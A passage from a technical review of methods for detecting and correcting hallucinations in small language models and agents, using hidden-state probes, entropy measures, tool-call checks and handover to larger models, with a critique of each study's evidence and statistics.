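| Llama-3-8B, SQuAD | 0.580 | 0.586 | 0.782 |
| Llama-3-8B, Natural Questions | 0.761 | 0.757 | 0.766 |

EPGS is best in every row, but the other columns raise a doubt about the test. If the answers agreed, semantic entropy would score close to 0.5, as it did for Tan and colleagues. Its score of 0.761 means that wrong answers still varied more than right ones, so some of the errors in this test were not very consistent.

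The score may also depend heavily on the model's confidence in the name. The gradient g and the curvature that the theory uses to tell facts from errors both shrink towards zero as the probability of the name approaches 1. A wrong name with a probability of 0.95 would therefore look more fragile than a right one at 0.999, even if the model had learned both in the same way. Liew and colleagues compared EPGS with an entropy measure over whole answers, but not with the obvious control, the probability of the name alone.

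Their mathematical argument doesn't settle the matter either. It assumes that the undisturbed gradient is zero, but S is a multiple of that gradient's length, so S would be zero for every answer. The amount of noise also matters more than they acknowledge. They report fluctuations of under 2%, yet for Llama-2 on SQuAD the AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.80 as they varied the noise. They concede that rare facts may look as brittle as errors, which is a serious problem for small models because their rare facts most need checking.

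In *The Digital Dunning-Kruger Effect*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) make a more modest claim for a detector called GHOST, which is mainly for "confused" hallucinations, where the hidden states are unstable from layer to layer. In stubborn hallucinations, they say, the hidden state settles too early, and they use this as an additional signal. A classifier combines these geometric measures with the output probabilities.

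GHOST beat other detectors that read hidden states on four test sets, including PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying popularity. It performed nearly as well as detectors that use only the output, with over 90% less computation. These overall scores can't establish how well the early-settling signal works, because GHOST may succeed mostly by catching confused errors. Correct answers about well-known facts might also settle early. A more useful test would compare stubborn errors with equally confident right answers, using only the early-settling measure.

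### Answers based on a supplied text

When a model answers from a document, its answer is grounded if the document supports it. *ContextCheck* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes text that is factually incorrect from text that its sources don't support. Suppose a document wrongly says that UNICEF won the 2020 Nobel Peace Prize. A model that answers "UNICEF" is wrong even though its answer is grounded, while the correct answer, "the World Food Programme", would be ungrounded.

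Some tests, such as NQ-Swap, deliberately create a conflict between a passage and what the model has learned. NQ-Swap replaces the right answer in the passage with another name, and the model passes if it gives the substituted name. *Hallucinations as Orthogonal Noise* (2026) used NQ-Swap to test Llama-3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, using a method that adjusts hidden states during generation. The method made answers more faithful to the passage and kept performance high on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, where the model answers from memory. Both kinds of test matter because a method that forces a model to follow the text can weaken its use of what it has learned.

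To detect unfaithful answers from the inside, one can compare what the text contributes with what stored knowledge contributes. The text contributes through attention, while stored facts can come from the small network in each layer. Cheang and colleagues computed the part of the attention result that came from the subject's name, and the same formula works for a passage:

a = Σₖ Σₕ Aₕₖ vₕₖ

Here k indexes the tokens of the passage and h indexes the attention heads. Aₕₖ is the weight head h gives to token k, and vₕₖ is the vector the head passes on from that token. If a is short when the model writes a name, but the small network strongly favours that name, the name probably came from memory.

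But a long vector doesn't guarantee that the model used the passage correctly. In Cheang and colleagues' experiments, the contribution from the subject was about as large for associated errors as for right answers. Likewise, a model can draw heavily on a passage about two companies and attribute one company's profits to the other. Still, many unsupported statements do come from ignoring the text, so attention weights can be more informative than hidden states for this task, as they were in an earlier comparison on unsupported tokens.

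Blocking attention to the passage would be a more direct test. If the probability of the name barely changes, the model could produce it without the passage. The answer may still be faithful, because the model's memory and the passage often agree. The test identifies where an answer came from, but a user still has to compare the answer with the passage to know whether the passage supports it.

When an answer is based on a document, a separate model can read the document and judge whether each sentence follows from it, which isn't possible when the answer comes from memory. For document-based answers, signals from inside the answering model are therefore most useful for speed, or for detecting conflicts that don't show in the output entropy, like the one Liang and colleagues produced between memorised codes and codes in the prompt.

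### Separating truth, recall and consistency

No experiment described so far varies truth while holding both recall and consistency fixed. Tan and colleagues held consistency fixed for errors but not for right answers, and they didn't measure recall. Cheang and colleagues selected errors for strong recall, which also selected for confidence. Yax and colleagues compared truth with consistency but did not include recall.

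A suitable experiment could combine their methods. A small model would answer several thousand questions about well-known subjects, 100 times each. A judge would label every answer. The researchers would measure consistency as the share of samples that agree with the greedy answer, and recall by blocking attention to the subject. They would then train a probe in the usual way to predict correctness, and test it on new questions in three matched comparisons:

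| Comparison | If the probe tracks truth | If it tracks recall | If it tracks consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong answers with equal recall and consistency | Above 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right answers with strong and weak recall, equal consistency | 0.5 | Above 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right answers with high and low consistency, equal recall | 0.5 | 0.5 | Above 0.5 |

The figures are AUROCs. In the last two rows, they measure how well the probe's score separates strong from weak recall, or high from low consistency. A probe could track more than one property, and then more than one comparison would be above 0.5.

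The matching also has to cover question type. If most errors concern birthplaces and most right answers concern spouses, a probe could succeed by recognising the question type. Each wrong birthplace should therefore be paired with a right one for a subject of similar fame. Sample size also matters, because with 200 answers on each side, chance alone can move the AUROC of a useless probe by almost 0.06 in either direction. With 1,000 on each side, the margin is about 0.025, which would be small enough to detect a weak signal of truth.

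Two controls would make the result easier to interpret. One is a probe on a different small model that only reads the answers, which would test whether the signal is specific to the model that wrote them. The other is to score the answers by their token probability alone, which should give a result close to 0.5 in the first comparison if the matching on consistency worked.

Matching can't exclude every other difference, so a second version of the experiment could use invented facts. Researchers would train a model on texts about invented people, each with a false birthplace that appears equally often. For half of these people, a few documents would also give the true birthplace. Researchers would train the probe on facts about other people, then test it only on the false birthplaces that the model repeats in every sample. If the probe flagged the contradicted birthplaces more often, the model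 would have retained some trace of the conflicting evidence. For the other half, nothing in training distinguishes the false birthplace from a true one, so a detector that relies only on this model's internal states couldn't be expected to find the error.

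## Errors across reasoning steps and tool calls

Developers also use small models to build agents, which are programs in which a model works through a task in many steps, often calling tools such as a search engine or a calculator. A false statement does more damage in an agent than in a single answer because later steps build on it. Suppose a user asks an agent to write to the head of the organisation that won the 2020 Nobel Peace Prize. If the model names the wrong laureate in its first step, the letter will be useless even if the model correctly identifies that organisation's director, finds the address, and writes the letter without further mistakes.

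### How small error rates add up

If each step succeeds independently with probability p, all t steps succeed with probability pᵗ. With a 5% error rate per step, all 20 steps succeed 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula around to get the number of steps H that a model can complete with a given success rate s:

H ≈ ln s / ln p

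A model that gets 95% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 14 steps. With 99% of steps right, it has the same chance on a task of 69 steps, and with 99.9% right, on a task of 693 steps. Two models that score almost equally on a test of single steps can therefore differ tenfold in the length of task they can handle.

The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues use it only as an illustration, and the error rate was not constant in their experiments.

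### Errors make further errors more likely

The test by Sinha and colleagues requires no planning or recall of facts. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one word and must add its number to a running total. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and had them answer without reasoning first.

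All but the two 4-billion-parameter models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the share of runs without a mistake fell below half within 15 turns. With a constant error rate of 1% per turn, 86% of runs would have had no mistakes after 15 turns.

The error rate per turn rose as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was already wrong, so inherited mistakes can't explain the rise. To find the cause, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so the length of the text alone lowers accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more errors.

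Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. It plausibly occurs because language models learn to continue a text's existing patterns, so a text full of mistakes is likely to lead to more. Larger models performed better with long histories, but self-conditioning persisted even in models with over 200 billion parameters.

Errors are therefore not independent, so the average error rate alone doesn't determine how often a model completes a task without error. That depends only on the error rate in steps with no earlier mistake. Suppose a model errs in 2% of steps until its first mistake and in 20% of steps afterwards. Over 20 steps, its average error rate is about 5%, but it completes 67% of tasks without error, compared with 36% if errors were independent at the same average rate. The other third of its runs contain about three errors each. A detector that catches the first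 error in such a run may also prevent the later ones.

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. In Qwen3 models trained to do this, accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trains these models to produce correct results more than likely continuations. It may also help that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns. Deleting old turns also helped models that don't reason first, but this works only when the task doesn't depend on those turns. Asking models to recheck their totals had mixed results, and the Qwen3 models that reason first often made mistakes while checking.

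Looking up words and adding numbers is far simpler than most work that agents do, so Sinha and colleagues also read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a simulated home). These estimates are weaker evidence than the experiment. An agent may repeat a mistake because the task is still as hard, and nobody reran these tasks with the early mistakes removed.

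### The case for small models in agents

Most agents send all their requests to one large general-purpose model. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) argues that small models should handle these requests because each is comparatively simple, and it outlines a procedure for converting existing agents.

A chain of simple requests can still be unreliable, though. In Sinha and colleagues' test, the 8-billion-parameter model also handled a single step easily, but larger models lasted many more turns. If a small model gets 99% of steps right and a large one 99.9%, they complete 82% and 98% of 20-step tasks, and 37% and 90% of 100-step tasks. The argument for small models is therefore strongest when tasks are short or something catches their errors along the way.

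Ricco and colleagues open their paper on APORIA with the same concern, that hallucinations are a particular problem in multi-step and agentic settings. But their dataset consists of single factual questions, and they did not test an agent. Their classifier would also be impractical for an agent. They estimate that it needs 30 to 50 labelled answers to each question. Because an agent faces a new question at every step, a 20-step task would take 600 to 1,000 labels.

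### Finding the first wrong step

Most detectors give one score to a whole answer. Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, try to find the first wrong step in a chain of reasoning. They expect hidden states to move in a regular way during correct reasoning and to jump suddenly at an error.

They built two detectors. The "teacher" uses labels that say which steps are correct:

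1. Average the last-layer hidden states of the tokens in each step to get one vector per step.
2. Subtract the average of the correct steps in the same solution, and divide by their spread.
3. Project the result onto the 16 directions in which first errors stand out most from correct steps.
4. Compute each step's position, its distance from the previous step, and how abruptly the path changes there, and have a small neural network turn these numbers into a probability of error.

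The directions in step 3 are the leading eigenvectors of

M = (μ₁ − μ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ + C₁ − αC₀

where μ₀ and C₀ are the mean and covariance of the correct steps, μ₁ and C₁ are those of the first errors, and α is 1. Like the Fisher direction, this favours directions in which the two groups differ and correct steps vary little.

In step 4, the velocity is ‖z_t − z_{t−1}‖ and the acceleration is ‖z_t − 2z_{t−1} + z_{t−2}‖, where z_t is the projected vector of step t. If four consecutive steps lie at 0, 1, 2 and 7 on a line, the velocity rises from 1 to 5 at the last step and the acceleration rises from 0 to 4.

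The teacher is unusable in practice because step 2 requires the labels of the solution it is scoring. Alvarez and Baheri treated it as an upper limit on what the hidden states reveal. They then trained a "student", a recurrent network that reads the raw hidden states of a finished solution and learns from the labels and the teacher's probabilities.

ProcessBench and PRM800K contain mathematical solutions with a label for each step. HaluEval and TruthfulQA test factual accuracy, and Alvarez and Baheri split texts from these two datasets into sentences where they had no step boundaries. The first three rows show the AUROC for single steps, and the others show how often each detector located the first error.

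| Detector | ProcessBench | PRM800K | HaluEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, AUROC | 0.910 | 0.985 | 0.940 | 0.960 |
| Student, AUROC | 0.750 | 0.998 | 0.884 | 0.965 |
| Linear probe, AUROC | 0.678 | 0.913 | 0.786 | 0.900 |
| Teacher, first error | 68.7% | 88.4% | 68.7% | 93.2% |
| Student, first error | 34.4% | 92.9% | 78.6% | 96.8% |
| Linear probe, first error | 24.4% | 68.8% | 68.7% | 89.3% |
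| Token entropy, first error | 46.3% | 43.8% | 42.3% | 68.5% |

The student beats an ordinary linear probe on all four datasets, but on ProcessBench it locates the first error less often than token entropy does, which needs no training.

Some of the student's AUROC may come from the position of each step. Alvarez and Baheri label every step after the first error as wrong, so late steps are labeled wrong more often than early ones. A network that reads the steps in order could therefore beat chance using position alone. Testing a detector that uses only the step number would show how much position contributes.

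The teacher has a different advantage: the average it uses includes the correct steps being scored. Even if hidden states were pure noise, with no difference between right and wrong steps, the average of five correct steps would on average lie closer to those five than to other steps. The expected squared distance would be 0.8 times the variance for the correct steps and 1.2 times for a wrong one. If a solution has only one correct step, step 2 of the method places that step exactly at zero. The teacher's scores therefore overstate how much hidden states reveal about errors, though it isn't clear by how much.

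Alvarez and Baheri tested whether the detectors transfer between models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, training both on one model and testing them on others. The teacher's AUROC stayed between 0.90 and 0.92. The student's was about 0.94 on the model it was trained on and between 0.33 and 0.59 on the others. They conclude that every model contains the signal but the student learns it in a form that doesn't transfer to other models. The teacher may be stable partly because it receives the correct labels for each new solution, whichever model produced it.

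The student's failure on other models is unsurprising because the coordinates of one model's hidden states have no fixed meaning in another. Its failure on new datasets is more serious. When Alvarez and Baheri left one dataset out of training, the student's AUROC on that dataset was between 0.51 and 0.63. Even the teacher's AUROC fell to 0.59 on ProcessBench.

The hidden states of about 84% of first errors lay more than one standard deviation from those of correct steps, but the steps after them partly returned to the same region as correct ones. This fits the example of the letter, in which every step after the mistake was sound. If this observation holds up, it matters for agents, because a detector that misses the first error may find nothing unusual later.

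Alvarez and Baheri also prove that their approach finds the first error with high probability if that error stands out clearly enough from the correct steps before it. The guarantee weakens as the chain gets longer, because each correct step is another chance for a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of correct steps and the first error is in step 20, the detector has a 17% chance of raising a false alarm before that step. They acknowledge that no detector of this kind is guaranteed to find an error whose hidden states look like those of correct reasoning, and a confident error may well look that way.

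### Choosing among finished solutions

*HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) uses a language model's hidden states to choose the best of several solutions the model has written to a math problem. It saves the hidden state at each boundary between steps, and a small transformer with about 2 million parameters reads these states and ranks the solutions. The transformer learns only from whether each final answer was right, so nobody has to label individual steps.

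HSRM matched or beat a verifier with 55 million parameters in 15 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. The verifier must reread every solution, while HSRM reuses hidden states that the model has already computed. But 55 million parameters is very small for a verifier, so the comparison doesn't show that hidden states are more informative than a strong model's reading of the text.

Choosing among samples can help a great deal. If a model solves a problem in 40% of attempts, eight independent attempts include at least one correct solution 98% of the time, and a perfect verifier would find it. The method can't help with consistent errors, because there is no correct sample to choose. It is also hard to use in an agent whose actions have lasting effects, such as sending emails, because the rejected attempts can't be undone.

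### Wrong tool calls

To use a tool, a model writes a structured request that names a function and supplies values for it. For a loan calculator, these might be the amount, interest rate and term. A request with the wrong interest rate looks just like a correct one, and the calculator will return a normal-looking result.

In a talk on their work, Yeats and colleagues reported that probes can detect such errors from hidden states. They tested 15 models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a fixed set of tasks in which a model has to write the right call. Their score is the AUROC of a probe on test data, using one layer of each model. These are some of the results:

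| Model | Parameters (billions) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 | 0.75 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 | 0.74 |
| Ministral 8B | 8 | 0.76 |
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 8 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 0.87 |
| CoALM-8B | 8 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | 14 | 0.90 |
| Llama-xLAM-2-70B | 70 | 0.82 |
| CoALM-70B | 70 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 | 0.92 |

Model size explains only part of the variation in scores. The smallest models score low and a large model scores highest, but the eight models with 8 billion parameters range from 0.76 to 0.91. They average 0.83, compared with 0.86 for the three models with 70 billion. CoALM's small version scores higher than its large one. Differences in training seem to matter at least as much as size.

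*Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that could stop a wrong tool call before it runs. The detector takes last-layer hidden states from three places in the call: the start of the function's name, the argument values (averaged), and the closing bracket. A small neural network turns them into a probability that the call is wrong. The model already computes these states while writing the call, so the check adds almost no time.

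The data consisted of 2,411 tool calls per model, from tasks such as loan calculations and unit conversions. A call counted as wrong if its function or values differed from a reference. The comparison method was to ask the model for each call three times and check whether the answers agreed.

| Model | Accuracy of the detector | Accuracy of repeated sampling | Wrong calls caught by repeated sampling |
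|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86% | 95% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 93.5% | 73% |
| Qwen-7B | 74% | 94% | 45% |

Based on these figures, an estimated 24% of calls were wrong for Llama and GPT-OSS-20B, and 11% for Qwen-7B. Repeated sampling almost never flagged a correct call, so nearly all its mistakes were wrong calls that it missed. For Llama, it missed 27% of the wrong calls, and these misses made up 6.5% of all calls. Dividing 6.5 by 27 gives about 24%.

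Approving every call would then be about 76% accurate for the first two models and 89% accurate for Qwen-7B, so the detector would beat this majority-class baseline only for GPT-OSS-20B. This assumes that Healy and colleagues tested both methods on the same mix of calls. If they tested the detector on equal numbers of right and wrong calls, its accuracy would be more impressive, but it could not be compared with the accuracy of repeated sampling.

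Repeated sampling missed more than half of Qwen-7B's wrong tool calls, probably because the model often made the same wrong call three times. A detector that reads hidden states would be most useful for the missed calls, but Healy and colleagues don't report how well their detector does on them.

They also don't separate the kinds of error. Ordinary software can catch a call to a function that doesn't exist, or one that lacks a required value, by comparing the call with the tool's specification, so these errors don't need a probe. The useful figure would be the detector's score on calls that match the specification but are still wrong.

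### Changing the decision from inside

Healy and colleagues list four possible responses when a detector flags a step: block the call, ask the user to confirm it, switch to a fallback, or prompt the model again. Another option is to push the hidden state towards the right decision. In *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, Li and Li (2026) tried this on seven models with 3.8 to 9 billion parameters.

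In Li and Li's main dataset, the model must choose among four actions: answer directly, call a tool, ask the user for more information, or decline. For each common type of mistake, such as calling a tool when it should decline, they trained a probe to recognise it and found a direction that counteracts it. If the probe flags a mistake, the software runs the input again and adds a vector in that direction to an earlier layer.

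On Qwen2.5-7B, this corrected 92 decisions and made 13 correct ones wrong. The direction matters, since on each of three other models, none of the 59 random directions tested at equal strength did as well as the real one.

An intervention can also replace one wrong decision with another. Qwen3-8B called a tool in 87 cases where it should have declined. The intervention changed 52 of these decisions, but only 38 became correct. In the other 14, the model made a different mistake. Counting only the calls that disappeared would have overstated the benefit.

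The damage to correct decisions can be much larger. On Phi-3.5-mini, the intervention produced a net gain of 55 correct decisions. But the probe fired on 93 decisions that were already right, and the intervention made 52 of them wrong, so it must have corrected 107 wrong decisions.

These results are better than those of *Detection Without Correction*, where steering repaired none of the models' false answers. This may be because the model here only has to switch between four familiar actions. Even so, the intervention could not always correct errors that the probe could detect. Across the middle layers, the probe's accuracy stayed about the same, while the effect of the intervention dropped sharply.

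### Handing over to a larger model

Cactus, which develops software for running models on local devices, uses a probe with about 65,000 parameters to give a confidence score to every answer from Gemma 4 E2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. The probe reads the model's hidden states. If the score falls below a threshold the developer chooses, the software sends the same prompt to a larger model.

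All the results come from Cactus itself. On 12 benchmarks that Cactus kept out of training, the probe's AUROC averaged 0.814, compared with 0.549 for token entropy. Cactus trained the probe only on text and images, but its AUROC on audio was 0.79 to 0.88. Cactus claims that handing over 15% to 35% of queries is enough to match Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on most benchmarks. For MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, it puts the figure at 45% to 55%.

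The sources disagree about which model answers the queries handed over. The documentation names Gemini 3.1 Pro, while *Cactus Hybrid*, HenryNdubuaku's announcement for software developers, names Flash-Lite itself. Matching Flash-Lite would be less impressive if a stronger model answered those queries.

Cactus also reports that the probe's AUROC fell towards 0.5, the level of chance, when compression to 4 bits reduced the small model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro to 28%. Probes of this kind may therefore be least reliable for the weakest models, where they would be most useful.

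For agents, the most important caveat is HenryNdubuaku's advice to hand whole tasks to the larger model instead of single steps. Sinha and colleagues' experiment suggests a reason, since even artificial errors planted in the history made models less accurate. A larger model that takes over halfway would likewise be working from text that contains any mistakes the small one made, whereas a fresh start avoids them.

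### What a detector is worth over 20 steps

Suppose again that an agent errs in 5% of its steps, independently, and that a detector catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct steps. A 20-step task then has, on average, one error and 19 correct steps. The detector flags an average of 0.8 errors and 1.9 correct steps per task, so only about 30% of its 2.7 flags mark actual errors. If the agent erred in only 2% of steps, that share would drop to 14%.

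If the agent repairs every error that the detector catches and false alarms do no harm, the error rate falls from 5% to 1% per step, and the share of runs with no errors rises from 36% to 82%. The agent would need fewer than three source checks per task if it checked only flagged steps, compared with 20 if it checked every step.

The result depends heavily on what happens after a flag:

| After a flag | Flawless runs of 20 steps |
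|---|---|
| No detector | 36% |
| The agent repairs every real error, and false alarms do no harm | 82% |
| The same, with a detector that catches 53% of errors | 62% |
| The agent repairs every real error but spoils 56% of the correct steps flagged | 27% |
| The agent stops | 4% |

The third row uses a more realistic detector. If the scores for right and wrong steps follow bell curves of equal width, catching 80% of errors while falsely flagging 10% of correct steps requires an AUROC of 0.93, higher than any of the 15 probes in Yeats and colleagues' talk reached. Their models with 8 billion parameters averaged 0.83, at which a detector with the same false alarm rate would catch only 53% of errors.

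The fourth row uses the rate at which Li and Li's intervention spoiled correct decisions in Phi-3.5-mini. With that rate, the agent would do worse than with no detector. At these error rates, a repair does more harm than good if it spoils more than about 42% of the correct steps it is applied to. Checking a reliable source is therefore safer than automatically reversing a decision.

Stopping at every flag would be useless in a long task because about 95% of runs would end early, mostly because of false alarms. Handing the whole task to a larger model at the first flag would also send it about 95% of tasks, leaving the small model little to do. Limiting handovers to 5% of the tasks in which the small model makes no mistake would require a detector that wrongly flags at most about 0.26% of correct steps.

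Even the 82% is optimistic, since an agent can't always repair an error it has detected. If it asks the same model again, a consistent error will return. Tan and colleagues found that probes are also worse at catching consistent errors.

### Fixed datasets and live agents

The detection results for reasoning steps and tool calls, like Cactus' results, all come from fixed datasets. Healy and colleagues came closest to a live test because they ran working agents, but they compared each call with a reference and did not measure whether the detector helped an agent finish its task. In the evidence on long tasks, only the failed runs that Sinha and colleagues reviewed come from agents acting in an environment. Those runs are evidence of how errors follow one another, but not of whether a detector can find them.

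The difference matters because an agent's history changes as it works. After an undetected error, the model's hidden states depend on text that contains it, and a probe trained on clean histories may not work on those states. The student detector failed on unfamiliar datasets, which suggests that this risk is real.

The environment can also make errors less harmful than a fixed dataset implies. If an agent searches for an organisation that doesn't exist, the search returns nothing and the agent can try again, but a dataset that scores only the first call would count this as a failure. The wrong laureate in the Nobel example is harder to recover from because the organisation is real and has a director and an address, so the agent has no reason to recheck its earlier answer.
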